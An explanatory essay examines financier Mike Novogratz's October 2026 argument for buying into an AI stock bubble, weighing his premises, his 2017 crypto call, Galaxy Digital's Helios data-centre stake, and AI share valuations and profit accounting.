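# Mike Novogratz's October 2026 case for buying into an AI bubble

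## What Novogratz said in October 2026

In early October 2026 the American financier Mike Novogratz told an investors' conference in Greenwich, Connecticut, that artificial intelligence (AI) was the "biggest bubble of our lifetime", and that investors should buy in. A bubble is usually defined as a rise in an asset's price well above its fundamental value, sustained by the expectation of selling at a higher price. Fundamental value is the value of the cash an asset will pay its owner, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. Novogratz was recommending what economists call riding a bubble, which means holding an asset despite believing it is overpriced, and planning to sell before the price falls.

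Novogratz, a former hedge fund manager, founded and runs Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company listed on Nasdaq. Forbes puts his fortune at $4.3 billion, according to Tiarsmith's *Billionaire CEO* (2026), an article for the financial site 24/7 Wall St. He had used almost the same phrase about cryptocurrency in 2017.

### The date and the wording

The Greenwich Economic Forum is a yearly conference for institutional investors, asset owners, economists and policymakers. The 2026 conference was the ninth, and the cheapest advertised pass cost $3,000, so most of Novogratz's first listeners were probably professionals. According to WAIFC's *Greenwich Economic Forum 2026*, an event listing from an alliance of financial centres, the conference opened with evening cocktails on Monday 5 October and held its sessions at a harbourside hotel on the 6th and 7th.

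Tiarsmith dates the panel only to early October, but cites Bloomberg's report that gains in AI shares had taken the S&P 500, the main index of US shares, to a record that day. The index set that record on Tuesday the 6th. The news agency dpa-AFX reported that the main US averages slipped on Wednesday, in *U.S. Stocks Close Modestly Lower But Well Off Worst Levels* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), counted five losses for the S&P 500 in the six trading days since its all-time high, which places the high on the 6th. The panel therefore almost certainly took place on 6 October, unless Bloomberg's "that day" meant the day of publication.

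Few of the words in circulation are certainly Novogratz's, but "biggest bubble of our lifetime" is his. A longer remark appears in Greek in bankingnews.gr's *«Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, η μεγαλύτερη φούσκα της ζωής μας»* (2026), which took it from Bloomberg. Translated back into English, he said roughly that bubbles do not end the way things are ending today, that he knows they end spectacularly, and that this is not spectacular enough. "Pile in" comes from Bloomberg's account of what he urged. "Melt-up", the word in Tiarsmith's headline for a fast, record-setting rally in which investors rush to buy, is Tiarsmith's own, as is clear from the article. The Greek and American articles both rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

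The summary at the top of Tiarsmith's article also mentions a comparison with 1997 but doesn't explain it. It could refer to the American dot-com boom, which then had more than two years left to run, or to the Asian financial crisis, which began that July. Those readings would support opposite advice, so the mention adds nothing to the case.

### The market on 6 October

A share index combines many companies' share prices into one number, so investors can follow a whole market. The S&P 500 covers about 500 of the largest US companies and gives more weight to those with a higher total market value, so a few of the largest can move it on their own. The Nasdaq Composite covers the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where technology companies dominate.

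On the Tuesday of the panel, the S&P 500 rose 0.58% to 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite rose 0.45% to 27,599.79, its second record in two days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). It was the S&P 500's first close above 7,800. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, was approaching a market value of $6 trillion. Its revenue in the latest quarter had more than doubled from a year earlier, to $96.22 billion. Lisa Su, the head of Nvidia's rival AMD, had just told investors that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and AMD's shares gained 2.8%.

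Underneath, the picture was less even. Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, called the AI rally "narrow but relentless" and noted that high interest rates were hurting the rest of the market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). At the Swiss bank UBS the head of equities, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, kept a strong conviction in AI but warned clients that the gains had become concentrated and that they should diversify. (Tuesday itself was a poor illustration of this, since ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose and utilities led.)

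A Treasury yield is the yearly return on US government bonds. It sets a floor for other borrowing costs, because few lenders will accept less from a company than the US government pays them. On 6 October the ten-year yield dipped to 5.28% and the thirty-year yield was near 5.65%, close to levels last seen in 2002. The dip helped shares that day, as did a steadier oil price and fading bets on another rate rise by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But share prices were at a record while long-term borrowing was the most expensive in a generation, an odd combination that any argument for buying had to account for.

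### The argument in steps

Tiarsmith's account and the Greek quotation together give six premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is a bubble, the biggest "of our lifetime". (His words.)
2. Bubbles end spectacularly. (His remark, in translation and paraphrase.)
3. This one is not yet spectacular enough to be ending. (The same remark.)
4. AI-linked shares still look cheap on a price-to-earnings basis. (Reporters' paraphrase.)
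5. Rising long-term borrowing costs are a headwind, but will not stop the rally. (Reporters' paraphrase.)
6. Competition with China makes it unlikely that regulators or the industry will slow AI down, because both US parties see the race as existential. (Reporters' paraphrase.)
7. So investors should buy now. (Reporters' paraphrase.)

The argument depends on what "spectacularly" means. If it describes the crash, premises 2 and 3 establish only that prices have not crashed yet, which is no reason to expect them to rise. The more interesting reading is that bubbles go through a last phase of visible excess before prices fall, and that this phase was still to come. Bankingnews.gr read him this way, and so did Huxiu in its Chinese article *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?"), which summarised him as seeing a huge bubble whose frenzy had not yet peaked.

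His earlier remarks point in the same direction. In a May interview, circulated by the video channel Savvy Finance as *A Big Rally Is Coming... Prepare for a FACE-RIPPING Rally Before 2027* (2026), Novogratz said that great bubbles end with "something symbolic". For the dot-com bubble he named the merger of AOL and Time Warner, and for the Asian boom of the 1990s the fireworks at the handover of Hong Kong. His candidate for the AI boom was the stock market listing of SpaceX, alone or together with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On this reading, premise 2 is a historical generalisation that someone could check against past bubbles. It would fail if many of them had declined gradually without a symbolic event beforehand.

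Premises 4, 5 and 6 each concern something that might end the rally before any spectacular phase arrives: prices too far ahead of profits, borrowing that is too expensive, or government intervention.

The price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is a share's price divided by yearly profit per share. A $100 share in a company earning $5 a share has a P/E of 20. A forward P/E uses forecast profit instead. A low P/E makes a share look cheap, but it can result from either a modest price or unusually high profits. If that company's profit later halves, its P/E rises to 40 even if the share price stays at $100. Investors can also use the ratio to compare shares with bonds. At a P/E of 20, each $100 of shares represents $5 of yearly profit. On 6 October, $100 in ten-year Treasuries paid about $5.28 a year with almost no risk of default, so anyone paying more than about 19 times earnings for shares that day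 was counting on profits to grow.

This is also why premise 5 needs scrutiny. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and a payment that grows 3% every year after that. An investor who requires an 8% return should pay $100, which is $5 divided by the difference between 8% and 3%. If higher Treasury yields push the required return to 9%, the share is worth about $83, a sixth less, even if more expensive loans don't slow the building of data centres. The fall in value is larger when growth looks faster and longer-lasting, as it does for AI companies.

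Premise 6 is about the pace of the technology, which is less closely tied to share prices than it first appears. The internet kept spreading through the crash of 2000 to 2002, but most internet shares collapsed. A race that nobody dares to leave might even hurt shareholders, if it forces companies to keep spending after the returns have gone. If true, the premise rules out only one way for the boom to end, a political decision.

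Even if all three premises hold, the rally could end for reasons unrelated to valuation, borrowing costs or regulators. Customers might want less AI than the companies have built for. The supply of new shares might also exceed demand, a danger Novogratz had raised in May, when he estimated that the three listings would need $125 billion to $150 billion of new money.

The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that an investor who buys now will recognise the end soon enough to sell. Novogratz evidently saw this need, as Tiarsmith reports three signals that he watches for as reasons to get out: shares and the dollar falling together, a spike in bond yields, and foreigners selling Treasuries. In an ordinary scare, investors sell shares and take shelter in dollars and US government debt. If shares, the dollar and Treasuries all fell at once, money would probably be leaving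 the United States. These are odd signals for an AI bubble, since none of them concerns AI. The second is also too imprecise. Yields were already near a 24-year high while he was speaking, so the signal must refer to how fast they rise rather than how high they are. Otherwise, it was already present on the day he said to buy.

Someone who accepted premise 1 but distrusted the missing premise could stay out, or could bet on the fall by short selling or buying a put option. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A short seller who sells at $100 makes $50 if the price halves, but loses $100 if it doubles, and more if it keeps rising. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date, and investors use it as insurance against a fall. If a one-year right to sell at $100 costs $12, its owner makes $38 if the price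 halves and loses only the $12 if it doubles or rises further.

In May, Novogratz had told investors to "keep dancing when the music's playing" and, if they wanted protection, to buy long-dated puts and avoid short selling. He conceded that puts were expensive, but said they cost far less than shorting Nvidia at $5 trillion and watching it go to $10 trillion. That advice is broadly consistent with the October speech. Buying with protection is more cautious than the proposal in the headlines, although paying for it reduces the gains that are the reason for buying.

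### Which kind of bubble

Premises 1 and 4 look hard to reconcile, because it isn't clear how AI shares can be both cheap and a bubble. Whether they can depends on the definition of a bubble, and economists have never agreed on one.

The textbook definition of a bubble is a price well above fundamental value, which is C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ and so on, where each C is the cash the owner will receive in a given year and r is the yearly return that investors require. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the future payments, and for a young industry small changes in the assumed growth produce enormous changes in the total. Under this definition, premises 1 and 4 can both be true only if today's profits are a bad guide to lasting profits, so that the P/E makes the shares look cheaper than they are. If the profits do last, the shares may be good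 value, in which case a buyer doesn't need to worry about selling in time.

Economic historians tend to define a bubble by how people behave. Charles Kindleberger, in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), described it as a stage in a recurring sequence in which a real innovation raises profits, credit expands, newcomers buy because others have grown rich, and the process eventually reverses. Robert Shiller, in *Irrational Exuberance* (2000), described a feedback loop in which rising prices create enthusiasm, the enthusiasm spreads from person to person along with stories that justify the prices, and new buyers push prices up again. Neither account requires the price-to-earnings ratio to be high throughout.

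Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller, used a much stricter definition. He defined a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline. A large rise followed by a large fall is not enough, because good news might have been followed by bad. Someone has to be able to identify the bubble reliably beforehand, and Fama did not think anyone had shown they could.

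Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, judges whether an asset is in a bubble by looking for four kinds of excess: in its valuation, in how much of it people own, in investment and in debt. Huxiu's article reports his argument that AI showed all four in October 2026. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, also called AI a classic bubble that week and thought it was close to bursting.

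Novogratz's remark fits the views of Kindleberger and Shiller. He was describing a process with a typical final stage, and he judged how far along it was by the mood of the crowd and hardly at all by what the companies were worth. This removes the contradiction with premise 4, since a mania can be under way while profits are still keeping up with prices. But Fama's objection still applies. A historian can date the end of a mania in hindsight, but an investor who means to profit from one has to recognize the end at the time or very soon after, and Fama doubted that anyone could.

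## His earlier bubble calls and his stake in AI

Novogratz had given almost the same advice about cryptocurrency nine years earlier, so his record offers a small test of Fama's doubt. He also had a stake in AI, since by 2026 his company was borrowing billions of dollars to build AI data centres.

### The 2017 call

On 28 November 2017, Novogratz told a conference in New York that cryptocurrencies were in a bubble that would be the biggest "of our lifetimes". He was starting a $500 million fund to invest in cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin had passed a record $9,900 earlier that day, according to *Novogratz Says Crypto Will Be Biggest Bubble of Our Lifetime*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Capital Markets in Africa.

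"Bubbles start around ideas that are often right," he said. He expected the technology to change financial markets eventually, and thought bitcoin would win as a store of value while many rivals failed. His 2026 argument is similar, but it also includes the premise that AI shares are cheap. The bitcoin episode can't be used to assess that premise, because bitcoin has no price-to-earnings ratio and pays its owner nothing, so the textbook formula puts its fundamental value at zero. The episode is relevant to the premise missing from his argument, that a buyer will recognise the end of the bubble in time.

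Bitcoin doubled in under three weeks, to a peak near $19,800 on 17 December. It fell below $7,000 by early February 2018 and reached a low of about $3,200 in mid-December 2018, 84% below the peak. The table shows what $10,000 put into bitcoin on the day of the speech would have been worth, ignoring fees and tax.

| Date | Bitcoin price | Value of the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2017 | $9,900 | $10,000 |
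| 17 December 2017 (peak) | about $19,800 | $20,000 |
| Mid-December 2018 (low) | about $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 30 September 2025 | $114,056 | $115,200 |
| 30 June 2026 | $58,559 | $59,200 |
| Late October 2026 | about $80,150 | $81,000 |

The prices for September 2025 and June 2026 come from Galaxy Digital's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's second-quarter report to US regulators. The October price comes from the ticker above Hunt's *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit* (2026), an article on the crypto news site The Block.

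So the same purchase doubled the listener's money, lost two-thirds of it or multiplied it by eight, depending on the day of sale. The eightfold gain is an excellent return of about 26% a year. But whoever earned it held on through an 84% crash instead of selling before it, and had to wait until June 2019 to get their money back. Their gain supports Novogratz's view that bitcoin would last, but is little evidence for the plan of getting out in time. Anyone following that plan had to act quickly, because the price dipped below $9,900 within two days of the speech and, after the December peak, was back below that level by mid-January.

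In the week of the speech, Novogratz told CNBC that bitcoin could easily reach $40,000 by the end of 2018. It finished that year near $3,700. But on 22 December 2017, five days after the peak, Bloomberg reported that he had shelved the $500 million fund because he disliked market conditions, and that he thought bitcoin might drop to $8,000. His caution was right, and it spared the fund's would-be investors a terrible first year.

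The end of the crypto bubble also hurt Novogratz's own company. He went ahead with Galaxy Digital, a merchant bank for the crypto industry, which listed on a Canadian exchange in August 2018 and lost about $273 million that year. He had noticed the turn within days, but Galaxy still held enough crypto to lose that much. This suggests that recognising the end of a bubble is not enough to avoid losses, particularly for someone whose business depends on the asset.

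His listeners also faced a different risk from his. Novogratz said he had begun buying bitcoin at $90, so his earliest coins were worth 110 times what he had paid when the price was $9,900, and still about 35 times at the 2018 low. Someone who bought on the day of the speech had no earlier gains to offset the fall.

### Fortress, Luna and the end of speculation

Before crypto, Novogratz was a partner at the bank Goldman Sachs and then, from 2002, a senior figure at the investment firm Fortress. There he ran a macro fund, which bets on currencies, interest rates and whole markets more than on single companies. Fortress's stock market listing made him a billionaire in 2007. In October 2015, after nearly two years of losses, Fortress decided to close the macro fund, and he left. This background may explain why the exit signals he gave in October 2026 were the dollar, bond yields and foreign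 demand for Treasuries, which macro traders watch in any bubble.

The Luna affair did more damage to his reputation. Luna was a cryptocurrency that Galaxy bought early and Novogratz promoted, even getting a Luna tattoo in January 2022. That May it lost almost all its value within days. New York's attorney general alleged that Galaxy had promoted the token while selling its own holdings without proper disclosure. In March 2025 Galaxy agreed to pay $200 million to settle the civil claims. Galaxy Digital reported that it still owed $120 million of this in mid-2026, and that the settlement also required tighter controls on its trading and its public statements about cryptocurrency. A proposed class action over Galaxy's disclosures about Luna, which names Novogratz personally, was at an early stage in Ontario.

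Patience does not rescue everyone who buys into a bubble. Luna's buyers never got the second chance to sell at a profit that bitcoin's buyers had, as shown in the bitcoin table. A buyer in 2017 or 2021 had to pick an asset that would survive as well as a date to sell.

By February 2026 Novogratz thought crypto's "age of speculation" was ending. He told a CNBC forum that its future lay in "real world assets with much lower returns", such as shares traded as digital tokens. Benzinga's *Galaxy CEO Mike Novogratz Says Crypto's 'Age of Speculation' Is Ending* put bitcoin more than 45% below its October 2025 high at the time, and noted that over the past year it had moved with fast-growing technology shares. On an earnings call shortly before, he had described early holders taking more profit than he expected, and how selling by speculators tends to set off more selling. It was a fair description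 of a bubble deflating, and it came after most of the fall. (Bitcoin fell further by June and then recovered, so that by late October it was about a fifth above its February price.)

### The May 2026 podcast

Novogratz made his May remarks about a "symbolic" end to the boom on his own podcast, All Things Markets. His candidate was the IPO of SpaceX, alone or with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.)

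He gave two reasons why these listings could mark the top. The first was that Elon Musk's plans for data centres in space and colonies on the Moon would inspire the last hesitant investors, until "everyone's in and there's no one else to buy". The second was the size of the three companies, which he valued at a combined $4 trillion. Webull's *Space X, OpenAI, Anthropic IPOs Could Mark The Bull Market Top*, a reprint of a Benzinga article, pointed out that big institutions would probably have to sell some of their current winners to pay for the new shares.

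But he also described a last surge before the end. If the conflict in the Middle East eased, oil would fall to the $60s a barrel, and Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, could cut interest rates by the end of the year, which would give the market the "last juice" it needed.

He also had an unusual reason for recommending puts to investors who feared the top was near. In *A Big Rally Is Coming... Prepare for a FACE-RIPPING Rally Before 2027*, he conceded that this insurance would not bail them out, but said that when it started to pay, it would give them the courage to accept that the world had changed and sell their shares. However, a put gains most of its value after prices have begun to fall, so this signal to sell would come late.

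In the same conversation he said that people get rich by riding trends, and that they have to "handcuff" themselves to the chair to avoid selling what keeps rising. That is hard to combine with his advice to be very quick to get out, because an investor who has practised ignoring every reason to sell must suddenly act on the right one.

Novogratz seems to have gotten some details wrong. His model for buying puts was a trader he called "King Leopold", who he said had left Anthropic and held $4 billion or $5 billion in puts. He almost certainly meant Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and whose fund had disclosed about $8.46 billion of put exposure to chip companies. Novogratz was also bullish when asked whether bitcoin would regain $85,000 by mid-July, but it ended June at $58,559.

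### Are May and October consistent?

Novogratz's two calls are broadly the same. Both times he thought AI was in a bubble that had further to run, and he wanted investors to be in it. Telling people to keep dancing differs less than it seems from telling them to pile in. Only the second asks for new money, but an investor who wouldn't buy a share at today's price has little reason, apart from tax, to go on holding it.

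Novogratz's reasons changed more than his conclusion did. In May, he expected falling interest rates to drive the final surge. That support was gone by the time he spoke in Greenwich, when traders were debating whether the Federal Reserve would raise rates again, but he still recommended buying. He may have had a good reason, perhaps the growth in AI companies' profits over the summer, but none appears in the accounts of the speech.

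He also changed his sign of the bubble's end, from a giant IPO in May to trouble in the dollar and the bond market in October. An investor could watch for both, but they might conflict, since a huge listing could go smoothly while Treasuries were selling off, or the reverse. He had left open whether SpaceX's listing alone would mark the top, or all three companies' listings together. That makes the prediction hard to refute, because after any one listing there is another to wait for.

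The advice to buy puts does not appear in reports of the October speech. He may have repeated it and the reporters left it out, or he may have become more confident. Without that protection, an investor depends entirely on selling in time.

### What Galaxy has riding on AI

In October 2025 Novogratz described Galaxy as "half a data-center company and half a digital-assets company", according to The Block's *Galaxy profit jumps 1,500% in record quarter*. The data-centre half is essentially one site, the Helios campus in Dickens County, West Texas. Galaxy bought it in December 2022 as a bitcoin mine, a warehouse of computers that earn new bitcoin by doing calculations. Mining and AI both need a lot of electricity. Galaxy stopped mining there in early 2025 and began converting the site for AI.

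Its only tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI and has 15-year leases covering three phases of construction. In the table, "computing power" is the electricity available to the tenant's computers, and "total power" also includes electricity for cooling and other uses.

| Part of Helios | Computing power | Total power | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (CoreWeave) | 133 MW | 200 MW | Completed by June 2026 |
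| Phase II (CoreWeave) | 260 MW | 400 MW | From spring 2027 to early 2028 |
| Phase III (CoreWeave) | 133 MW | 200 MW | During 2028 |
| No tenant yet | – | 830 MW | Not fixed |

The Texas grid operator had approved all of this power, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, but Galaxy had found a tenant for only about half of it. Galaxy was also planning more sites in Texas, most without approved power.

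The leases should bring in more than $1.2 billion a year on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Galaxy Digital Reports $85 Million Q2 2026 Net Loss* (2026). Galaxy had received very little of that by the time of the speech. Its first lease revenue, $18.9 million, came in the second quarter of 2026. On its earnings call for that quarter, Galaxy Digital (2026) told investors to expect about $80 million a quarter from Phase I, with more than 90% left after the site's running costs. That margin excludes interest, which is a large cost here.

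To build Phase I, Galaxy arranged a loan of up to $1.4 billion from Deutsche Bank. For Phase II, it sold $3.5 billion of five-year notes in July 2026 at 9.875%, covering 85% of the cost. Interest on those notes is about $346 million a year. If CoreWeave pays the same rent per megawatt in Phase II as in Phase I, Galaxy will collect about $625 million a year from the new buildings, and more than half of that will go to interest. The parent company has also guaranteed that Phase II will be completed, whatever it costs. Galaxy also owed $2.1 billion on notes that holders can exchange for its shares.

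Galaxy's exposure to AI is larger when measured by net assets than by total assets. Data centres made up $2.5 billion of its $10.8 billion in assets at the end of June, or 23%. But most of the crypto assets are matched by debts to customers and lenders. After subtracting each division's liabilities, data centres account for about $1 billion of $2.7 billion, or 37%, slightly more than the crypto business.

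Galaxy still earned most of its profit outside its data centres. In the third quarter, the last before the speech, it reported $455 million of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation. EconoTimes' *Galaxy Digital Reports $323 Million Q3 2026 Profit* (2026) broke this down into $395 million from the company's own investments and treasury, $69 million from data centres, and a $9 million loss in the crypto business. The balance should shift sharply over the next two years. Hunt put the crypto business's adjusted gross profit for the quarter at $71 million. If it stays at that level and CoreWeave pays the full $1.2 billion a year, AI data centres will supply about four-fifths of the gross profit of Galaxy's two operating businesses.

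Novogratz valued Helios at well above $15 billion in his April 2026 letter to shareholders, according to Whale Alert's *Galaxy Digital files inaugural Nasdaq annual report* (2026). In August Galaxy was buying back shares at about $20 each, which valued the whole company at roughly $7.9 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable, because shareholders own only what is left after debt and building costs. Still, investors were evidently much less sure than he was that the site would earn what he hoped.

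### How far the stake matters

Novogratz had a clear interest in other people buying AI shares. When investors are enthusiastic, CoreWeave can more easily keep raising the money it needs for chips and rent, and Galaxy can more easily find the tenants and lenders it needs for the rest of Helios. Galaxy tells shareholders in its *Form 10-Q* that its founder holds much of the voting power and may have different interests from theirs.

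Novogratz's earlier bubble calls and his stake in AI don't make his argument wrong. They don't affect whether AI shares were cheap relative to profits or whether higher yields would end the rally. His stake matters for the claims that listeners had to take on trust, especially his judgement that the bubble was not yet "spectacular enough" to end. Nobody else can check that judgement against a published number, and he has strong reasons to believe it because he is borrowing at nearly 10% to build data centres.

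Calling AI a bubble can be a sales pitch to investors who hope to sell at a higher price, and Novogratz used the word in 2017 while raising money for a crypto fund. The admission does show some candour, since someone promoting AI would be unlikely to call it a bubble, and this makes his first premise more credible than it would be coming from a rival.

His company's investment in AI might also suggest that he believed what he said, but it was a different bet from the one he recommended. Galaxy earns rent from CoreWeave under 15-year contracts. It could come through a crash in AI shares quite well if CoreWeave kept paying, and it could do badly in a rising market if CoreWeave stopped. Someone who bought Nvidia shares in October needed the price to rise and had to sell at the right time. Galaxy can't get out quickly, because a half-built data centre takes a long time to sell.

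Galaxy's president, Chris Ferraro, was less reassuring about politics than the speech had been. He said on the second-quarter call that "physical delivery and political headwinds" were already constraining the supply of new data centres. This helped Galaxy, because scarcity makes a site with approved power more valuable. Ferraro's remark doesn't contradict the claim that rivalry with China would prevent a slowdown, because local opposition to data centres is not the same as national regulation of AI. But it suggests that politics could slow the building of AI infrastructure even if both parties in Washington wanted to win the race.

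## Were AI stocks cheap relative to profits?

Novogratz's claim that AI shares looked cheap was roughly true for the largest companies. Nvidia and the big cloud companies had far lower price-to-earnings ratios in 2026 than the leading internet companies had in March 2000, and the ratio for the S&P 500 was close to its ten-year average. But there were several reasons to think that AI companies' profits in 2026 were unusually high, which would make their shares look cheaper than they were.

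### The ratios in 2026 and 2000

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, the second quarter of its fiscal 2027, up 106% from a year earlier. Net profit rose 126% to $59.7 billion. In the following quarter, revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, and net profit was $65.3 billion. Novogratz spoke before Nvidia published those later results on 17 November, but investors already expected similar figures because the company had forecast revenue of $108 billion.

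*Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 21.4% in a month to $186.64 in early November, so they cost about $237 at the time of the speech. That was about 30 times the profit per share of the previous four quarters. Analysts' average forecast of profit per share for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, rose from $12.81 in August to $15.91 in November, so the forward P/E in October was between 15 and 19.

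| Shares | Date | P/E on past profit | Forward P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6 October 2026 | about 30 | 15 to 19 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | March 2026 | 25 to 30 each | – |
| Palantir | March 2026 | about 220 | – |
| S&P 500 | 29 October 2025 | – | 23.1 |
| S&P 500 | 4 September 2026 | – | 19.5 |
| S&P 500 | 5 November 2026 | – | 17.7 |
| Cisco | March 2000 | about 200 | about 130 |
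| Nasdaq-100 | March 2000 | – | about 60 |
| S&P 500 | March 2000 | – | about 25 |

The ratios for Palantir and the four cloud companies (the "hyperscalers", which buy most AI chips) divide market values from Sarkar and Wells's *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) by the profits the companies reported for 2025. The recent S&P 500 figures come from Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet, for 2025; FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) for September; and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) for November.

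Nvidia is usually compared to Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic. Each sold the hardware for a boom and became the most valuable company in the world. Relative to past profits, Cisco's stock was nearly seven times as expensive as Nvidia's. The S&P 500's forward P/E in September was between its ten-year average of 19.0 and its five-year average of 19.8. Both averages are lenient standards, since interest rates were much lower for most of the decade and the 25-year average was only 16.3.

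Not every AI stock was cheap relative to profits. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, was as expensive as Cisco had been at its peak, though its market value of about $360 billion was a small part of the boom.

Stocks looked much more expensive by Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted ratio, which divides the S&P 500 by the average of ten years' profits, adjusted for inflation, so that one very good or very bad year has little effect. The ratio has averaged about 17 since 1881, and before the dot-com boom it had never reached 40, even in 1929. It peaked at about 44 in December 1999 and was about 43 in March 2000. In October 2025 it was about 40. Over the next year the index rose by about an eighth and the ten-year average of profits probably rose about as much, so the ratio was probably still near 40 when Novogratz spoke.

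The market's forward P/E of 19 and Shiller P/E of 40 together imply that profits expected for the coming year were about twice their ten-year average. The forward P/E is more useful if profits have risen permanently, and Shiller's if they will fall back. Shiller's ratio works badly for a business that has changed. Nvidia's would be about 150, because the company sold mainly to video gamers for most of the ten years.

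### The case against a valuation bubble

Dan Loeb, founder of the hedge fund Third Point, thinks AI shares were fairly priced. According to Mohamed, in *Dan Loeb says AI is not in a valuation bubble*, Loeb argued that the big technology companies' earnings and cash generation justified their valuations. He also argued that the technology was still at an early stage, citing Anthropic's rapid progress.

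The best evidence for this view is that expected profits grew faster than share prices in 2026. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reports figures from Yardeni Research for the start of the year to 21 October. Expected profits rose 31%, while the forward P/E, the price investors pay for each dollar of expected profit, fell 13.5%. Growth in expected profits therefore accounted for more than all of the index's 13.3% gain (1.31 × 0.865 = 1.133). Van Doorn's *Stocks in this sector of the S&P 500 are getting more attractive* reported the same pattern in May, when the index was up nearly 9% and its forward P/E was down.

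This was a change from 2025, when Butters found that the ratio had climbed mainly because prices rose. It is also the opposite of what Shiller's feedback loop predicts. Nvidia is the clearest case. Its shares, which cost about $185 in early October 2025, rose by a little over a quarter in a year, while its quarterly profit per share more than doubled.

Those who share Loeb's view can also point to evidence behind the forecasts. Nvidia's management told investors that demand was growing by roughly 100% a year, but that limited supply would hold revenue growth to about 70% in fiscal 2028. In November it raised its revenue growth forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). None of the analysts had cut their fiscal 2028 forecast in the month before Duprey wrote. If those forecasts were right, investors were paying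 a below-average price relative to profits for the fastest-growing large company in the world.

I think this refutes the claim that AI share prices had lost all connection to profits, at least for the largest companies. It is much weaker evidence that the profits were sound. A falling forward P/E can mean that investors are missing a bargain, or that they have begun to doubt the forecasts. Duprey calculated that if analysts cut their forecasts for Nvidia by 30%, its forward P/E in November would rise from 13 to about 18, and a 40% cut would raise it to about 21. Neither figure is alarming, but he assumed that the share price would stay the same, which rarely happens when forecasts fall that far. Analysts have also missed downturns before. At the peak of the dot-com boom, they expected Cisco's rapid growth to continue, but its sales fell from $22.3 billion in the year to July 2001 to $18.9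 billion the year after.

### Profits at a peak

Suppose a share costs $100 and the company earns $4 a share, so its P/E is 25. Suppose also that a shortage of the company's product has let it charge enough to double its profit. Its normal profit is then $2 a share, and the share price is 50 times that. When the shortage ends, profit returns to $2. If investors still pay 25 times profit, the share falls to $50, even though nobody ever paid what looked like a high multiple.

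Investors in steel, shipping and memory chips know that the shares of a cyclical company often look cheapest near the top of the cycle, a pattern the analyst Nicholas Molodovsky described in the 1950s. Many American housebuilders, for example, had single-digit P/Es in 2005 and 2006, at the height of the housing bubble, because their profits came from the bubble. A company can therefore have a low P/E during a bubble if the bubble is in what it sells.

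Nvidia's profit depends heavily on its prices. For every $100 of revenue in the quarter to October, it spent about $25 on making the goods and $8 on research and overheads, which left $67 of operating profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was about 75%, up from a little over 60% around 2020. If competition forced prices down until the margin was 60% again, the same goods would bring in $62.50. With the same costs, operating profit would fall by 56%, to $29.50.

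It is uncertain whether margins will fall that far. Nvidia expected a margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, but Duprey reports that management thought this would be the low point. Its newest systems, Vera Rubin, brought in $40 billion for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity, compared with $25 billion for the previous generation, so customers were not yet resisting its prices. But a 75% margin on hundreds of billions of dollars of sales gives other companies a strong incentive to make competing chips, and several of Nvidia's largest customers design their own.

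### How accounting brings profits forward

The way companies account for chips also makes profits look better early in a building boom. When a cloud company buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records $100 of revenue at once. The buyer records the chips as an asset and spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. If it expects to use them for five years, it deducts $20 a year from its profits.

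Leaving out overheads, tax and whatever the buyer earns from AI, the two companies' combined profit rises by $55 in the first year, because Nvidia makes $75 on the sale and the buyer deducts $20. No customer has yet paid for any AI. In each of the next four years, the buyer deducts another $20 and Nvidia earns nothing from that sale. Over the five years, the two companies lose a combined $25, which is what the chips cost to make. The table extends this example to a buyer who keeps buying chips.

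| Yearly chip purchases | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 once, then nothing | +$55 | –$20 | –$20 | –$20 | –$20 |
| $100 every year | +$55 | +$35 | +$15 | –$5 | –$25 |
| $100, doubling every year | +$55 | +$90 | +$160 | +$300 | +$580 |

The boost to combined profits keeps growing while spending doubles every year, but it disappears by the fourth year if spending stays level. This matters most for the S&P 500 because the index includes Nvidia and its biggest customers, so an investor who buys it owns shares in both the seller and the buyers. Part of the profit growth that Yardeni measured must have come from this boost.

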